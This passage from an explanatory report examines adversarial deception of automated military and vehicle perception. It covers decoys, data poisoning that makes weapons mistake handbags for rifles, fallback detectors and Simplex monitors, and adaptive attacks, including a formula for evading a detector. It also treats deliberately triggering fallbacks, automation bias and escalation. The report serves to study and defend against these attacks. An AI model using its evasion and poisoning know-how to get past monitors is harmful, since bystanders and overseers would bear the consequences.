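The effect may not last. As with the radar reflectors, retraining can restore recognition, but only after someone notices the problem. Moore worried that if a model takes six months to update, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. DefenseScoop reports that Central Command wanted tools that would let its own staff build a new model within seven days.

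In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. It claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, while The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed. The Moscow Times describes video of drones landing on two radar planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The video doesn't show what happened to the planes afterwards, so the raid may not be a good test of the tyres.

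But people were flying these drones, and a person can easily recognise a plane with tyres on it. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that the pilots steered by live video over Russian mobile networks, probably with some AI help in picking out weak points. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* cites the security service as saying that drones that lost their connection continued along programmed routes using AI. Those flights would be a better test of whether tyres fool software, but the two drones in the video were still connected until close to the end. The raid therefore shows only that tyres don't reliably protect a plane from human pilots.

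### Painted aircraft and other decoys

Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels. The War Zone reports a painted submarine with a fake sail (the tower on top of the hull) at a Russian naval base, and thinks both were probably meant to draw missiles away from real targets. Its article *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* describes warships in the Black Sea with dark paint over large parts of the hull, which may have been meant to stop missiles from recognising the ships' shape.

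Russia and Ukraine have both used physical decoys, Ukraine more often as of 2024. Reports on these decoys describe them and their likely purpose, but not how often missile software chose a decoy over a real target. A hit on a decoy doesn't show that the software chose it, because a person may have picked the target from a photograph and given the missile its coordinates. An investigator would need the missile's record of what it detected to measure the decoys' effect on its software.

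General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately reject a simple inflatable fighter jet. He said a decoy has to imitate the aircraft's signature and pattern of activity as well as its appearance. If he is right, better recognition will make cheap decoys less useful, and the decoys that still work will be more likely to fool people too.

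### Where redirected fire goes

Whoever places a decoy influences where the missile lands. A missile that hits a bomber painted on the tarmac at Engels damages the surface of a military base, but someone could also place a decoy beside a block of flats.

An enemy could also try to make civilians look like targets. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines an enemy making an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw its fire away from his own soldiers. The weapon could aim well and follow its rules of engagement, yet kill shoppers because it mistook their handbags for rifles.

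This has some technical basis. In 2017, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they turned it. But they had made the turtle themselves, and an enemy can't easily alter the handbags of everyone at a market. The enemy might instead corrupt the weapon's training data so that it learns to confuse handbags with rifles. Kwik treats this as the other main kind of attack specific to AI.

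The law of war generally allows deception, including camouflage and decoys, but forbids some methods, such as using civilians as shields. A force that is deceived when using a weapon still has a duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions. If a hacker takes over a weapon and fires it, Kwik considers it straightforward that the hacker is the attacker and takes on those duties. It's less clear who is in control when nobody has taken over the weapon but it misidentifies a target because of a pattern an adversary made. Each side could then accuse the other of being the attacker and deny responsibility for the deaths.

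Kwik proposes deciding such cases by whether the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability would determine whether the manipulation counts as an attack, and whether the main duty to take precautions stays with the weapon's user or passes to the manipulator.

Someone who makes handbags register as rifles near an armed machine can foresee that it will shoot people carrying handbags, so the duty should pass to him. If he instead lays tyres on a bomber parked at an isolated airfield, he expects a missile to miss it and has little reason to expect civilian deaths. Laying tyres on a plane beside a crowded terminal would be harder to excuse, because a missile that fails to recognise the plane may hit the terminal.

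An untargeted attack is harder to judge than a targeted one. Suppose a soldier disrupts an armed sentry robot's camera to get past a gate, and the robot shoots a bystander. The soldier can truthfully say he didn't know what the robot would do. But if that excused him, attackers would have a reason not to learn how their attacks work. It would be better to judge him by what a reasonable person in his position would have expected. He knew the robot was armed and people were nearby, so he could have foreseen a shooting even if he couldn't have predicted who would be shot.

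The robot's owner may have had less warning. Kwik points out that a model may cope with a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker, and that people may be unable to see the pattern that causes the failure. But an owner who knows that the enemy uses such patterns, and still lets the robot fire in a crowd without human approval, could also have foreseen the death, so holding the soldier responsible shouldn't excuse the owner.

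## Falling back to cautious behaviour when inputs look wrong

The owner of an armed robot can decide in advance what it does when its inputs look wrong, even though they can't stop an adversary from showing it a misleading pattern. A *fallback* is a cautious behaviour that an agent switches to when it judges its inputs unreliable. The agent needs a detector to make that judgement and a rule for what to do next, and either can fail on its own. A sentry robot might miss a forged image and carry on as usual, or detect the forgery but injure a bystander as it backs away.

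### How an agent can tell that something is wrong

The detector that needs the least computation uses the network's confidence. If a classifier normally gives its top answer a probability of 97% but gives it 40% on a new image, the owner can treat that image as suspect. An owner with more computing power can train several networks separately and raise an alarm when their answers differ, since networks that give the same answers on familiar inputs often give different ones on strange inputs.

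A detector can also compare each input, or the activations it causes inside the network, with those from training. Gleave and colleagues showed with simulated robots that this method can flag harmless opponents too.

Cross-checks test for contradictions, such as a camera detecting a pedestrian where the LiDAR shows empty road, or a detected pedestrian vanishing after a few milliseconds. They work best when the sources are of different kinds. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), running several copies of a learned component gives little protection because the copies can share a design fault, whereas different algorithms or sensors share fewer faults.

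An owner can also monitor how close the machine is to danger, such as its distance from the nearest wall, instead of checking its inputs. This works whether the danger comes from an attack, a bug or bad weather, as long as the measurement is right.

### What the agent can do next

Each of the usual responses depends on something that an attack may have taken away:

| Response | Example | What it depends on |
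|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Target-recognition software leaves an object unlabelled | Someone else can do the job |
| Stop | A car brakes and stays where it is | The machine can stop, and the place is safe |
| Return | A drone flies home | A reliable position |
| Ignore one sensor | A car drives on radar alone | Knowing which sensor is wrong |
| Ask a person | A sentry sends its video to a guard | A working link and enough time |
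| Switch controller | A simple program takes over the steering | Reliable inputs for that program |

Ignoring an input can work very well, as it did for the blinded runner that beat its adversary in 99% of games. It can also do more harm than the attack, as it did for one of Mohan and colleagues' highway-driving agents.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can prove properties of a simple program that they can't prove of a large neural network. The *Simplex* design uses both. The network normally controls the machine, but a monitor can switch control to the simple program.

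*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They can run the fast program and check that its output is in order, which takes little time. If it finishes late or gets the order wrong, they use the slow one, so the combination always sorts correctly even when the fast program fails.

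Steering is harder to check because there may be no single right command. Sha's monitor instead rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts the rest without checking that they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the main software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

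Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to machines controlled by neural networks. One machine had to balance a pole on a rotating arm. They described its condition by four numbers, $x$, and estimated the region from which the simple controller could recover:

$$x^\top P x < 1$$

The matrix $P$ sets the shape of this region, and the left-hand side grows as the pole gets closer to falling. When someone pushed the machine hard, the network began to lose control. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and then back to the network. The cautious behaviour had to be active because turning off the motor would have let the pole fall.

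Their other machine was a small rover that drove itself along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the rover got closer still, the monitor stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds, the time between LiDAR readings.

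The rover's monitor used only LiDAR, and the camera's images went only to the software on the network's side, so an attacker who deceived the camera couldn't mislead the monitor. But the network also used the LiDAR. Mirrors like those that hid a traffic cone from a car's sensor could therefore deceive both, and the rover would probably drive into the cone.

Sha's conditions for a safe design explain this gap. The monitor and the simple controller must run on time, and faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt them. The simple controller must also work correctly despite every fault on the engineers' list. If false sensor readings aren't on that list, the proof doesn't cover them.

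*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't need to do everything the network can. A car's backup controller, for example, might only be able to brake. This makes it easier to verify, but every false alarm then leaves the car stopped in the road.

### Why most alarms are false

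Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs, and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal inputs. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

The detector rarely mistakes a normal input for an attack, but normal inputs are so much more common than attacks that it still raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

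The rover took a LiDAR reading ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. At that rate this detector would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, one every ten seconds. If each of them stopped the rover until a person responded, it would hardly move. Its operators would soon raise the threshold, so that only stranger inputs set off the alarm. Suppose they found a setting with far fewer false alarms that still caught 60% of attacks:

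| Per million inputs | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 100 | 99 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 38% |

The operators would find the new setting much better because they see every false alarm but may never learn about the 39 extra attacks that the detector misses.

Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They judged this acceptable because the network could normally command no more than 1 metre per second.

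Requiring two alarms in a row before falling back would only partly reduce false alarms, because fog that triggers an alarm in one frame will still be there in the next. The delay also gives an attacker one frame before the agent becomes cautious.

Whether a detector with so many false alarms is worth using depends on what the mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the harm from acting on a corrupted input, and $c$ the cost of falling back for nothing. If falling back prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

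$$pL > (1-p)c$$

With the original threshold, $L$ has to be more than 101 times $c$. It probably isn't for a delivery robot that might drop a parcel. For a sentry about to shoot someone, it easily could be, even though 99 in 100 alarms would be false, because each alarm means waiting only a few seconds for a guard to look at the video. An owner could therefore use a sensitive threshold for firing and a higher one for ordinary driving. The rover's graded speed limits follow similar reasoning, because an unnecessary slowdown does less harm than an unnecessary stop.

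The calculation also treats the rate of attacks as fixed, but an adversary can choose it. A sentry might face no attacks for three years and then a corrupted image in every frame for one afternoon. Almost every alarm that afternoon would be real, but the guards would have spent three years learning to dismiss alarms. An adversary could also train the guards to ignore alarms by setting off harmless ones every night.

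### Networks that drift towards a default

An agent might become cautious on strange inputs without a separate detector. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards a constant. This constant is usually close to the best answer the network could give without looking at the input at all:

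$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct output for training example $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $N$ is the number of examples. For a classifier, the constant is how often each label occurred in training. The drift appeared across eight datasets of images and text, with several network designs and three kinds of loss.

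One proposed explanation is that a trained network responds strongly to patterns like those it learned from. A strange input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The remaining signal comes mostly from biases, which are numbers inside the network that stay the same whatever the input.

As inputs get stranger, a network's predictions can drift towards a constant, and designers can arrange for that constant to lead to a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer about a picture. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label would earn an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the network's predictions for strange pictures drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. The agent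 picked the option with the highest predicted reward, so it abstained more often as the pictures got stranger. An ordinary classifier did about as well on normal pictures but never abstained, and it earned much less on strange ones.

The same arithmetic could make an agent more violent. Suppose a sentry learns from recorded scenes, with a reward of 1 for firing at a real attacker, −4 for firing at anyone else and 0 for holding fire. If 90% of the scenes show real attackers, because its designers mostly collected those, the average reward for firing is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, and the sentry would tend to fire when its inputs look strange. Holding fire becomes the default only if fewer than 80% of the scenes show real attackers. This is an extrapolation, since Kang and colleagues tested single decisions and left agents that act over many steps to future work.

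The drift towards a constant output can also fail when someone designs the input to deceive. Kang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to alter images given to a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's outputs were further from the constant than for normal digits, even though the altered images were less like the training data. The signals inside the network grew instead of shrinking, perhaps because the method pushes an image towards the patterns that the network responds to most.

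Another exception was accidental. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs drifted towards its constant when the photographs were blurred, but its estimates kept rising when they were speckled with noise. The researchers suspect the speckles registered as wrinkles. So a sentry designed this way might become cautious when someone smears mud on its lens, but the designer can't count on the same response to a calculated patch.

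### Attackers who plan for the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to avoid it while still misleading the policy. Let $D$ be the detector's score for how suspicious an input is, and $\tau$ the score that sets off the alarm. The untargeted attack then becomes

$$\min_{\eta} \; \pi(a^* \mid x + \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; D(x+\eta) < \tau$$

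In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs inputs to evade the detector. Security researchers have used such attacks to break many published detectors that worked well against attackers who ignored them. An attacker without access to the detector may be able to practise on a copy, or send trial inputs and see which ones it flags. No general-purpose detector is yet known to withstand every attacker who can study it.

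The detector still limits the attacker, because some perturbations that would have worked now set off the alarm. Raising $\tau$ to reduce false alarms lets some of them through again. The detection rate in the base-rate example therefore depends on $\tau$ and on the attacker. A detector that caught 99% of last year's attacks could catch a far smaller share of those from someone who has studied the system.

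A detector that looks for strange inputs may miss deceptions that resemble the training data. A civilian car with "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" written on it looks much like a police car, and a good inflatable aircraft looks much like a real one. These scenes are also the most likely to cause competent failure, such as accurate fire at the wrong target, so this kind of detector is probably better at preventing confused behaviour than competent failure. Cross-checking with another sensor has a better chance of catching the deception, because an inflatable aircraft may look real on camera but not in infrared.

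### No action is safe everywhere

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran her over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it started moving again to pull out of the traffic lane. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her 20 feet, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recounts.

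*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that pulling over was meant to be cautious, bringing the car to a "Minimal Risk Condition", a state that poses as little danger as possible. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and its rule for side impacts was to pull over. A side camera had part of the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software didn't recognise them as a trapped person.

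The car also requested help from Cruise's remote staff, who connected when it was partway through the manoeuvre. It might have driven up to 100 feet if its wheels hadn't slipped. The software treated the slipping as a fault and slowed the car to a stop. It hadn't detected that the pedestrian's body was the cause, so it was luck that this safety rule ended the dragging.

In its recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. But a rule to stay still after every collision would leave some cars on railway crossings or in fast traffic. The right response depends on what has happened, and an agent with unreliable inputs may not know that.

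Stopping has also caused problems. In November 2026, several Waymo robotaxis couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams. The company temporarily paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping at a flood is safer for a passenger than driving into it, but it may be more dangerous for an ambulance stuck behind the car.

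Waymo's cars have already borne out that concern by disrupting emergency responders, according to a CNN investigation cited in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). By Waymo's own figures, its cars cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, so caution may well reduce harm overall while shifting some of it to people outside the car. Expansion adds to the difficulty. Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that they kept meeting situations they had no scripted response for.

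Some of the Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco traffic around 4 July 2026 had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*), so not every stalled robotaxi is an example of a fallback. Nobody was attacking any of these cars, so the accidents and jams show how a cautious rule can go wrong when conditions are merely unusual.

### Setting off the fallback on purpose

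People have also stopped robotaxis deliberately. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, and the cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. The protesters only had to know that the car would stop when something was badly wrong in front of it, and didn't need the network's weights, a substitute model or practice in a simulator.

A known fallback turns an untargeted attack into a targeted one. If the agent has a reliable detector and always stops when the detector is triggered, any sufficiently strange input will make it stop. Cruder attacks work better, since the attacker now wants to trigger the detector.

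For some machines, falling back to cautious behaviour would be a serious weakness, because an enemy could trigger it deliberately. An air-defence battery that holds fire when its radar picture looks wrong might spare an airliner, but an enemy could corrupt the picture just before launching missiles. An enemy could also tamper with a supply convoy's inputs to stop it at a chosen bend in the road, then ambush it there. A drone that flies home when its inputs look wrong could lead an enemy to its base.

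A predictable fallback nevertheless reduces the risk of violence. Take the version of the armed sentry in which an untargeted attack raised its chance of firing to 27%. Suppose the owner adds a detector and locks the gun whenever it sounds. If the detector catches 99% of attacks, the chance of a shooting falls to about 0.3%. If the operators have raised the threshold until it catches only 60%, the chance is about 11%. (Both figures assume that the detector is equally likely to miss attacks that lead to firing and attacks that don't.)

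The fallback also changes which attack is easiest. An intruder who just wants to get past the sentry gun can hold up something absurd and wait for the gun to lock, instead of risking an obscure perturbation that might make it shoot. The owner may lose control of the gate, but the intruder has much less reason to try anything that could get a bystander killed.

Careful design can reduce that drawback. An intruder gains little by setting off the alarm if the sentry responds by locking its gun, keeping the gate shut and calling a guard, but he gets what he wanted if it withdraws and leaves the gate open. The owner could also randomise the response so that nobody could plan around it, but this would give up some of the predictability that made the fallback safer. It would be better to vary only harmless details, such as which guard gets the call.

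Falling back to cautious behaviour does not stop an attacker who wants the agent to shoot someone. The attacker will look for an input that the detector accepts and the policy treats as a threat, and a visitor who convincingly resembles an armed intruder may provide one.

### What US policy asks of weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires something like a fallback. Autonomous weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits their commanders and operators intended. If they can't, they must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement."

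This rule depends on the weapon detecting that it has reached a limit. A drone whose navigation an enemy has spoofed may calculate that it is still inside its permitted area when it is several miles outside. One that mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle may not alert its operator, because it has detected no problem. Other parts of the directive require testing against adversaries who adapt and require AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, but they don't specify how a weapon should detect deception.

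The directive's text may change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum on the same subject gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That period has ended, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised version as of early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

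Asking an operator also requires a radio link, which an enemy may jam while deceiving the sensors. Ending the attack would then be the cautious choice, and the directive allows it, but designers don't always choose caution. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after losing the connection. This makes military sense, because otherwise a cheap jammer could defeat the drone. However, if the drone was following the wrong vehicle, the operator could no longer call it off.

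## Attacking an adversary's automated sensing as an escalation risk

An army that jams a radar or misleads a drone's camera usually hopes to avoid a fight or to win one more cheaply. If the software behind the sensor controls a weapon, or advises people who do, the attack could start or widen the fighting instead. *Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. The argument that attacking automated sensing is a gamble on escalation has four premises:

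1. The attacker can't test the attack on the real system.
2. The system's response may include force.
3. People may not stop that response in time.
4. The other side may believe that someone intended it.

None of these holds for every target, so the risk depends heavily on which system the attacker deceives.

### What the attacker can test

In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks points out that even if we could estimate the likelihood of an attack on an AI's perception, we might not be able to predict exactly how the AI would respond. He was concerned with surprises for the AI's owner, but an army attacking an enemy's air-defence battery has the same problem, because without a copy of the system it can't test the attack repeatedly beforehand.

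An attacker may, however, be able to practise on a similar model. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns against building combat systems on publicly available models. Developers often adapt such a model to a new task by changing only a small part of the network, so its weaknesses would probably remain. An enemy could download the original and search it for inputs that cause mistakes, without the owner noticing. The paper recommends using several different models for the same task and revising them regularly, so that an enemy who obtains one can't rely on it.

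An attacker who practises on a public model can learn how to make the network misclassify an aircraft, but not what the whole weapon will do next, because that also depends on its other sensors, firing rules and crew. The lack of a realistic test is therefore a bigger problem when attacking an air-defence battery than when attacking a cheap camera drone, which the attacker might capture and study.

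### Whether the system would use force

Many automated sensors are unarmed. A deceived surveillance satellite can't shoot anyone, though people may act on its images. Armed systems may also fail harmlessly. Most of the deceived agents in simulated combat just fought badly, and a fallback that locks the gun can make shootings rare. Most attacks are probably unlikely to cause a violent response, but the risk still matters if the violence would be severe enough.

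An autonomous system can respond violently without malfunctioning. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by the US think tank CNAS, notes that such a system may follow its program correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. Human soldiers in a disputed area can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," which CNAS considered the machines of the time unable to do. Today's language models can follow broad instructions of that kind, but if an attacker falsifies what a model perceives, the model applies them to a false picture of the situation.

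### Whether people would notice

Danks thinks attacks on perception need not be destabilising if people supervise the AI, because the attacks rarely fool people. A driver can still read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, and no intelligence officer would mistake a turtle for a rifle. A person who sees what the AI has misread can correct the error. But a forged report or a good decoy may fool the person as well.

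Danks also admits that people may be unable to supervise the software that sifts surveillance data for them. Some sensors do part of this sifting themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. In a crisis, there may be no time to check. In Danks's extreme example, nuclear war, people would decide whether to launch, but AI may help produce the information on which they base that decision. He therefore worries more about attacks that corrupt what people believe is happening than about attacks on a machine's decisions.

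Rules on autonomous weapons don't remove this risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. More human review would help, but Shaza Arif argues in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that it also reduces some of the speed armies want from AI.

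### Crews who trusted Patriot

People who supervise an automated system may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called *automation bias*. The standard military example is the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that campaign, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two were friendly aircraft, whose three crew members died. Patriot had classified one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

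Hawley traces the errors to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers didn't fully fix the problem and crews didn't learn about it in training. The crews practised routine drills in a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

Requiring a person's approval didn't always help. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that in some of the incidents, Patriot could not fire without a person, and a crew member confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

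The false-alarm problem was also severe for these crews. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to SpaceNews's coverage of a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, nearly as many as Iraq launched. A crew that doubted a report had few ways to check it. The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" and that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft, according to MIT Technology Review.

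Although nobody had attacked Patriot's perception, the case shows how a crew might respond to such an attack, provided the false target looked ordinary to them.

People can also cause violence by misjudging a situation that a machine has identified correctly. In 1988, the Aegis system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. An attack that leads crews to distrust a working system could therefore be dangerous too. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that relying on AI too little can lead to escalation, as can relying on it too much.

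### An experiment with cadets

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs.

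The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's shape for themselves. Across all trials in these rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The higher figures are the relevant ones here because an attacker who corrupts the advice chooses when it will be wrong.

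The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is harder to interpret because the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible when mistakes happen by chance. But a good test record can't show whether an enemy is altering the system's inputs now, so an attacker could exploit that trust.

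The cadets' low error rate probably understates the problem in war. They were in no danger and could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas a Patriot crew sees a symbol on a screen. The experiment also couldn't measure failures to act when software raises no alarm, which is the error that blinding a sensor would cause. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military.

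### How the other side might read it

In another of the 2003 incidents, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery because he took it for an enemy missile site. An enemy would have even less reason than a pilot on the same side to assume that a threatening automated action was a mistake.

Suppose one country secretly corrupts the data in its neighbour's air-defence system to get a drone past, and the neighbour's battery shoots down one of the attacker's patrol aircraft. The attacker's air force may not know about the operation, so it treats the shootdown as an unprovoked attack. The neighbour then discovers the interference and concludes that it was preparation for an air raid, so each side believes the other started the fighting.

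Governments can recognise an accident if they have time and some trust. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Both governments called it friendly fire, although reports days later still differed on whether a Patriot battery or a piloted fighter had fired, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Because of that uncertainty, the incident isn't evidence of automation bias. Allies could wait for an investigation, but rivals on the edge of war might not. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, adds that AI can speed up operations, leaving people less time to think during a crisis.

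In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova (2026) expects adversaries to excuse AI-enabled attacks as accidents or a loss of control, and advises NATO not to adjust its red lines when they do. The advice makes sense, because otherwise anyone could attack and claim an accident. But if both sides follow it, a country whose weapon really was deceived may face retaliation even if it explains what happened.

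### Three ways that tampering could lead to escalation

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a brief by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three routes from AI failures to escalation.

Accidental escalation begins with an event nobody intended. Hoffman and Kim warn that interfering with an adversary's AI could cause unforeseen failures that spread to other systems. For example, an attacker might alter one radar's data to hide a convoy, without knowing that a missile battery 100 kilometres away uses the same data. The altered data could then cause the battery to misidentify an airliner as a bomber and fire on it.

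In inadvertent escalation, a leader acts on purpose but misjudges the effect. Hoffman and Kim expect this when an AI that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to the problem gives decision-makers bad information. For example, a commander whose software reports that the enemy is fuelling missiles might bomb the launch site in what they think is self-defence. If the report was false, the enemy would see the strike as unprovoked. A fallback on the weapon wouldn't prevent this, because a person ordered the strike and the weapon worked correctly.

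Escalation is deliberate when someone takes an action knowing that it will escalate the conflict. Here, the trigger is discovering that someone has compromised an AI system. Suppose a government finds hostile code in its missile-warning software. The code may never have had any effect, but the government can no longer be sure that it would be warned of an attack or that its own missiles would survive a first strike. If war already seems close, it may decide to strike while it still can.

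Good testing would reduce the danger of an accident but would do little about deliberate escalation. An attacker who knew exactly how the software would respond could still provoke a war if the owner found the code.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that nuclear powers seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. By that reasoning, an attack that damages this confidence could push a nuclear power towards faster and more automated responses, which would make the next deception more dangerous.

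### The gamble in numbers

Suppose an attack on a radar has a 0.7 chance of working and success is worth 10 units to the attacker. A violent response would cost him 200. If $q$ is the chance that the attack provokes violence, his average result is

$$0.7 \times 10 - 200q = 7 - 200q$$

The attack breaks even when $q$ is $7/200$, or 3.5%. The table shows how the result changes with what the attacker believes about $q$:

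| Chance of a violent response | Expected gain | Expected cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 0.2 | +6.8 |
| 1% | 7 | 2 | +5.0 |
| 3.5% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 10% | 7 | 20 | −13.0 |
| Either 0.1% or 10%, equally likely | 7 | 10.1 | −3.1 |

An attacker who can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% might settle on 1%, which is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one. At 1% the attack looks good. But the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, well above the break-even point, so the attack loses 3.1 units on average. The 1% guess understates the risk because it gives too little weight to the 10% possibility.

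Testing could show whether the chance of a violent response is low enough for the attack to be worthwhile. After $n$ trials without violence, an experimenter can be 95% confident that the chance is below about $3/n$. Getting this limit down to 3.5%, the break-even chance for a loss of 200 units, takes about 86 trials. If the response could start a war and the loss were 20,000 units, the break-even chance would fall to 0.035% and the attacker would need about 8,600 trials.

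An attacker needs fewer trials if he is sure that the chance of violence is either 0.1% or 10%. Seven peaceful trials would then make attacking the better choice, because a system with a 10% chance of violence would stay peaceful in all seven only 48% of the time. But he would need a good reason to rule out every other value.

These trials are useful only if the test copy responds as the real system does. Eighty-six peaceful runs against last year's software are weak evidence of how a battery will respond after an update, and a simulator can't easily reproduce the reactions of a frightened crew.

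The calculation also depends on what would happen without the attack. An armed system can make mistakes when nobody interferes with it, so $q$ should include only the violence that the attack adds. An attack that made a battery lock its launchers might reduce the danger. If enemy missiles were already on their way and doing nothing would mean losing 30 units, an attack that lost 3.1 on average would be much better.

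### The case for jamming as the milder option

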